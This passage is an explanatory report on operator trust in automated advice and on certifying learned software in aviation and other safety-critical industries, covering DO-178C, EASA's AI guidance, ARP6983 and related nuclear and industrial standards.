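Westin and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the trend. Controllers differ in how far apart they like to keep aircraft, and the extra information showed them the system's target distance, which made real disagreements easier to see. In one Italian scenario, the optimised solution had a target of 7.7 nautical miles. At the highest level of transparency, the half of the group whose own habits were closest to this target typically left the distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by about 2.6 miles.

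Matching the controller's habits had larger but inconsistent effects. Controllers agreed more with their personal solutions than with the optimised ones in one Swedish scenario, but less in one Italian scenario. The optimised solutions differed between the two countries, with targets of about 7 miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. The personal solutions were also rougher than planned. The 36 conflicts were too few to train a reliable model of each controller, so the researchers constructed the solutions from patterns in each person's choices.

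The trial gives better evidence about acceptance than about performance. It measured how quickly controllers responded and how far they moved the aircraft from the proposed separation, but neither measure shows whether a decision was good. Controllers rated their own understanding, but the trial did not test it by asking them to predict the next solution. None of the solutions was deliberately unsafe, so the trial could not show whether an explanation helps a controller catch a bad one.

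A chart in another paper from the project, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, has the same gap. It describes a system as "doing the right thing" if it matches the controller's preferences and "doing a strange thing" if it doesn't. But a strange solution may be better than a familiar one, which may be wrong. Thompson's chess program, for example, did something strange when it separated its king and rook.

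### From games to control rooms

Siu and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to the validation of real robots. Their participants had just learned the rules of an invented game and spent little time on each case; in the 2024 experiment, people who only read the specifications took about two minutes per question. An assessor has weeks, colleagues, and software that can search for counterexamples. A factory technician also knows the equipment, which would have been enough to catch the misreading of X22.

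Other differences make real work harder. The specifications in the experiments would fit in a paragraph, while those for a real system fill documents. Participants also knew exactly what winning meant. Hurley and colleagues point out that a computer could have checked their cases automatically because somebody had written down the rules of winning. People are needed for the requirements that nobody has written down, and experimenters have no answer key for those.

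It isn't clear how much expertise would help. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher in 2023, but familiarity made no significant difference in 2024, when only seven participants rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale. Siu and colleagues note that experts in formal methods build specifications more often than they audit them. Neither experiment included people who had spent years checking specifications for a particular kind of machine, whose performance matters most to a regulator.

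The ways people err are therefore more likely to carry over than the percentages. A reviewer who looks for a plan that works will miss the one that doesn't, as easily in a refinery as in a game. The obvious precaution is to give reviewers a specific run to judge, such as a counterexample from a model checker, instead of asking them to approve a formula.

### Trust and warranted trust

Several of these studies asked people how much they trusted or agreed with a system. An operator's trust is warranted only if it follows the system's reliability, so that the operator accepts good actions and stops bad ones. A single figure for trust or acceptance can hide a change for the worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are safe and 10 dangerous, and its developers add an explanation:

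| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions accepted, of 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Dangerous actions accepted, of 10 | 2 | 5 |
| All actions accepted, of 100 | 74 | 86 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 80 | 86 |

Acceptance and the share of correct decisions both rise, but the operator now lets through five dangerous actions instead of two. The explanation would look like a success in a study that reported only the last two rows. The bias towards approval is hard to notice in practice for the same reason. If nearly all the specifications that reach a reviewer are valid, a reviewer who approves everything will have an excellent record until an invalid one arrives.

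Westin and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the controllers' side. An explanation should help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, so people who understand a poor solution should accept it less often. Lower acceptance in their trial therefore counts as a failure of transparency only if the controllers were rejecting good advice, and the measurements can't show whether they were.

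Experiments also need to measure confidence. A researcher can ask participants for the probability that their answer is right, then average the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is right 45% of the time and always claims to be 90% sure gets an average error of 0.45. Someone equally accurate who always says 50% gets 0.25, and an operator like this will ask for help when it matters.

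### What a convincing operator study would measure

A study that could support the approval of a synthesised program would test the people who will supervise it, after their normal training, on a realistic simulator. It would include both correct actions that look surprising and malfunctions that look similar. In the tank example, the program might open the drain at a reading of 70 because a flow meter shows a surge coming, or because the flow meter is broken. The operator sees the same action in both cases and has to decide whether to override it.

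The researchers would count how often operators override a good action and, separately, how often they accept a bad one, and record whether each decision came early enough to make a difference. They would also hide the program and ask operators to predict what it would do next in situations they haven't seen. Some operators would get the explanation, and others would spend the same time practising without it, because the Island Game experiment showed that practice alone can be better.

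The hardest part of the design is including enough malfunctions. To be 95% confident that operators catch at least 95% of dangerous actions, researchers need to see them catch 59 in a row, by the same reasoning as for the Sizewell B software. If one run in 100 contains a malfunction, that takes about 5,900 runs, roughly ten times the 576 analysed in MAHALO. Researchers can save time by making malfunctions more frequent, but operators who expect them will watch more closely than they would on an ordinary night shift.

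## Aviation's approval rules and what they ask of learned software

Aviation regulators approve software mainly on evidence about how engineers specified, built and tested it. The standard they rely on, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), dates from 2011 and assumes that people write the program line by line. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the standard as one way to comply with the law, but few manufacturers try another.

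### Assurance levels, tracing and coverage

Before anyone writes code, engineers work out what a program failure could do to the aircraft. The worst effect determines the design assurance level (DAL), which determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | every condition within a decision, on its own |
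| B | hazardous, such as serious injuries or a crew that can no longer cope | both outcomes of every decision |
| C | major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | every line of code |
| D | minor, such as a routine change of flight plan | every high-level requirement, but not every line |
| E | none | nothing |

Suppose a warning must sound when the wheels are up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. At Level B, two tests are enough, one in which the warning sounds and one in which it doesn't. Level A requires three tests. Both conditions are true in the first, and a different one is false in each of the other two, which shows that each condition affects the result.

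From Level C upwards, engineers must also trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it, and trace each line back to a requirement. They write the tests from the requirements, then measure which lines the tests ran. If a line never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

### One requirement in a tree and in a network

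In 1992, C4.5 induced a take-off rule from a pilot's flights. The rule keeps the stick level if the nose is more than 4 degrees up, and otherwise pulls the stick back once the aircraft is moving. Suppose one requirement reads: "During take-off, the program shall keep the stick level whenever the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon."

The first test in the tree implements this requirement. An engineer would try the moving aircraft with its nose at 3, 4 and 5 degrees, and all three trials would pass. But the coverage measurement would show that the tree's other test, whether the airspeed is above zero, had never come out false. The engineer would then write the missing requirement, that the stick stays level until the aircraft moves, and add a fourth trial. The same measurement would have exposed the unreachable "conservative" branch in the steel-rolling program.

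The origin of the 4 is harder to explain. Under DO-178C, a detail that does not come from a higher requirement is a derived requirement, which engineers must justify and report to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. Here they would have to explain that the nose carries on to about 11 degrees after the stick levels. They can do this for one threshold, but the landing program from the same experiment had 8,542 lines. Engineers cannot justify thousands of thresholds by saying that the pilot flew that way, so an induced tree suits DO-178C only while it is small.

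Now suppose engineers train a network with 300 ReLU units on the same flights to output the stick position. No single weight implements the requirement, because every weight can affect the output at many nose angles. If the limit changes from 4 degrees to 5, an engineer can edit one number in the tree and repeat the related tests, but the network needs retraining, which may change all its weights and invalidate all the earlier evidence.

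An engineer learns almost nothing about the network from coverage, because the network's code is a short loop of arithmetic and one input runs all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. A badly trained network that kept pulling at 20 degrees would run the same loop with different numbers and reach the same coverage.

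A verifier such as α,β-CROWN could still prove that the stick stays nearly level for every nose angle from 5 to 20 degrees. The requirement needs some room above 4 degrees because the output of a ReLU network can't jump. Such a proof is stronger evidence than three trials, and a supplement to DO-178C allows proofs to replace some tests. But engineers can't trace backwards from the weights to show that the network does nothing beyond its requirements.

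Code that a language model writes is easier to fit into the approval rules because it is ordinary code. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Engineers would still need requirements that the language model did not write, as the misread sensor X22 showed.

### EASA's levels of automation

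For software that learns from data, EASA classifies systems by how authority is split between person and machine, separately from the harm a failure could do. The scheme in the March 2024 concept paper from EASA has three levels:

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | The system informs (1A) or supports a decision (1B), and the person decides and acts | advice on which way to turn |
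| 2, teaming | The system may decide and act, and the person oversees it and can always override it | a learned autopilot with an attentive pilot |
| 3, advanced automation | The system has full authority, with remote monitoring (3A) or no human involvement (3B) | a cargo drone that flies itself |

A Level 1 system can still be highly critical. For example, a pilot has only seconds to decide whether to follow a collision-avoidance advisory. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic.

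For this reason, EASA will also initially limit supervised learning, in which the data include the correct answers, to assurance Levels C and D, and unsupervised learning to Level D. EASA adds that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A constituent is the trained model together with the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. Developers therefore can't put a monitor inside the constituent and then treat the network as less critical, as they might hope to do with run-time assurance.

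### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw a software project as a V. The left side runs down from requirements for the aircraft to code, and the right side runs back up from tests of the code to tests of the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. In outline, the developer must:

1. Define the function and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model has to work.
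2. Collect data that represent the whole domain, check their quality, and separate the data for training from the data for testing.
3. Train the model and record how, so that an auditor can trace each version back to its data.
4. Test the trained model on independent data, and show how well its performance carries over to new inputs and withstands disturbances.
5. Convert the model for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
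6. Test the installed model against the original requirements.

EASA calls this evidence "learning assurance". It should show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected" and that the model has "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

Reading the learned tank rule did not reveal its fault, but Step 2 would have, because the worker's log left out the highest inflows. An induced rule should therefore go through these checks even if it is readable. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes inductive logic programming and expert systems among the techniques that need guidance.

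Step 5 deals with differences between computers, such as the rounding errors that can change a collision-avoidance advisory. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that any change to the computer running the model requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds.

### Explanations for assessors and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The agency distinguishes two uses of explainability.

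Developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need development and post-operations explainability. They want to know which inputs cause which outputs, where the model stops working, and whether its data are biased. They have time to study a detailed answer, and investigators also need recordings from the flight.

Pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explainability, which must suit the task and the few seconds they have. For the tank, the assessor might receive a chart of every combination of level and inflow at which the drain opens, while the operator needs to see only the last command and the valve's response.

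According to EASA, explanations are meant to help pilots and controllers trust the system, anticipate its behaviour, and understand its decisions. Trust is useful only where it is warranted, whereas comprehension experiments directly measure how well people anticipate the system's behaviour.

Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps for vision systems and rules extracted from networks as possible techniques. An assessor would have to check any extracted rules against the network. EASA also accepts that developers "may not always be able to open" the black box, and asks for other safety measures to cover the remaining risk. Michie and Johnston proposed a stricter rule, which would refuse certification to a system that nobody understands.

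These demands have a legal basis in the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and for people to oversee them. The act applies those requirements to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules take them into account. EASA is drafting those rules.

### The position in late 2026

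Nearly all the guidance specific to learned software is still a draft or a statement of intent:

| Document | Status | Treatment of learned software |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C / ED-12C | in use as an accepted way to comply | none |
| EU AI Act | law since August 2024 | requirements reach aircraft through aviation rules |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | guidance, applied to individual projects by agreement | Levels 1 and 2 |
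| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | draft, June 2026 | adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| EASA's proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) | draft, November 2025 | general standards for Levels 1 and 2 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft | assurance levels C and D |
| FAA roadmap | strategy, 2024 | principles, with methods agreed case by case |

EASA's proposed rules cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that in September the agency had not yet responded to them. A planned second proposal would adapt the general standards to particular parts of aviation. Reinforcement learning is further behind and first appears in the draft concept paper that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August.

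A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, is developing ARP6983/ED-324. The standard is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software, using the same W-shaped process. In August 2025, the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the committee's page on EUROCAE's site, *WG-114*, now gives a target of the end of the year. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

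According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft standard concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the installed model's properties, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether its data cover the whole domain. This is a reasonable demand, because a well-documented training process can produce a bad network. But a measured error means little if nobody knows how the developers chose the test data, so an assessor needs evidence about both the process and the model.

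Neither the FAA's nor EASA's initial approach allows a program to keep learning in service. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and starts with learned AI. EASA also starts with models trained offline. The network on NASA's F-15 that adjusted itself in flight would not qualify under either approach.

In the best-documented case to reach a regulator, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network for a deliberately modest task, recommending a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function is Level D. Collins described the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way for such evidence to meet its existing rules. The agreement covers the method of showing compliance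 and does not approve a product for sale.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but the agency's September 2026 account of its work lists none. Researchers have gone further than approved practice. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations up to Level C, including one of a system that recognises runway signs.

### Factories and nuclear plants

The functional-safety standard for industrial equipment, IEC 61508, grades each safety function from 1 to 4 by how much it must reduce risk. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it from grade 2 upwards. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives advice on AI but sets no requirements. It divides AI into three classes: AI that developers can check against existing standards, AI that needs additional measures, and AI for which no adequate measures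 are known. A small induced tree would probably belong in the first class. Many factories keep emergency stops and guards on a separate safety system, so the ordinary control program may fall outside IEC 61508, which makes PLC code from a language model easier to adopt. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, report that in May the EU removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation, and Ståhl and Romani object that technical standards can't replace legal protection in the meantime.

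Nuclear regulators put more weight on the design of the whole plant than aviation regulators do. Joint principles that the Canadian, British and American regulators published in 2024 classify uses of AI by the consequences of a failure and by how much the AI does without a person. Britain's regulator also wants evidence that the developers of safety software worked to a high standard and that independent specialists have examined the finished program. The statistical tests at Sizewell B were part of the independent examination. The reactor also has a second shutdown system that contains no software, so its safety does not depend entirely on the first. Aircraft have backups too, but they have less room for a separate system and can't simply shut down in mid-air.

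### Do the rules keep out safer systems?

EASA's initial policy rules out a network wherever a failure could be catastrophic, however well the network performs. Passengers would keep flying with the hand-written program even if a network missed half as many dangerous encounters in simulation. TCAS shows that readable rules can also be hard to improve. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that separate American and European approvals could make useful systems too expensive to build.

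ACAS X counts against the broadest version of this objection, because its advisories are computed and it still became an international standard after rigorous validation. But acceptance was slow, as researchers first proposed such designs in the 2000s.

It is also hard to show that a new system is safer. Katz and colleagues put the current rate at about one mid-air collision per 650 million hours of jet flight. The world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so this is roughly one collision every nine years. Nobody could show from flight experience, in a reasonable time, that a new system had halved the rate. The evidence would have to come from simulation, which may leave out the situations in which the network fails.

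The objection is more persuasive where learned software would not replace an existing system. For example, a camera and a neural network could warn a helicopter crew about an obstacle they would otherwise miss. Regulators can approve such a system in an advisory role at a low assurance level, provided that false or missing warnings don't make crews less careful.

### Do they let unreadable software in?

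Critics from the other side can say that learning assurance replaces an understanding of the program with a good test score. Suppose a network makes no errors in 10,000 independent test cases. By the same reasoning as for Sizewell B, this gives 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 0.03%. If the network makes one decision a second, that rate would still allow about one error an hour. Regulators normally want a major failure no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the limit for catastrophic failures would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 40 years of the world's jet traffic.

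These figures are also valid only if the test cases resemble what the aircraft will meet. Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, so they turned to safety nets. Letting a pilot override the system doesn't fully solve the problem either. The agency warns in its 2026 paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

Nobody measures such failure rates for conventional software either. Regulators accept Level A code without a billion hours of flight data because engineers have traced it to its requirements, reviewed it and tested it. That is a reason to accept evidence about how learned software was developed, but reviewers can inspect traced code in a way that they can't inspect a weight matrix.

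The rules confine learned software to uses where reading the code matters less. At Level D, DO-178C does not require tests to reach every line or engineers to trace every line to a requirement, even in a hand-written program, so a network that recommends a cruising altitude is not exempt from any check of that kind. Level C requires both for conventional software. If the ARP6983/ED-324 draft becomes an accepted standard, learned software at Level C will rely on evidence about data and performance where conventional software needs traceable code.
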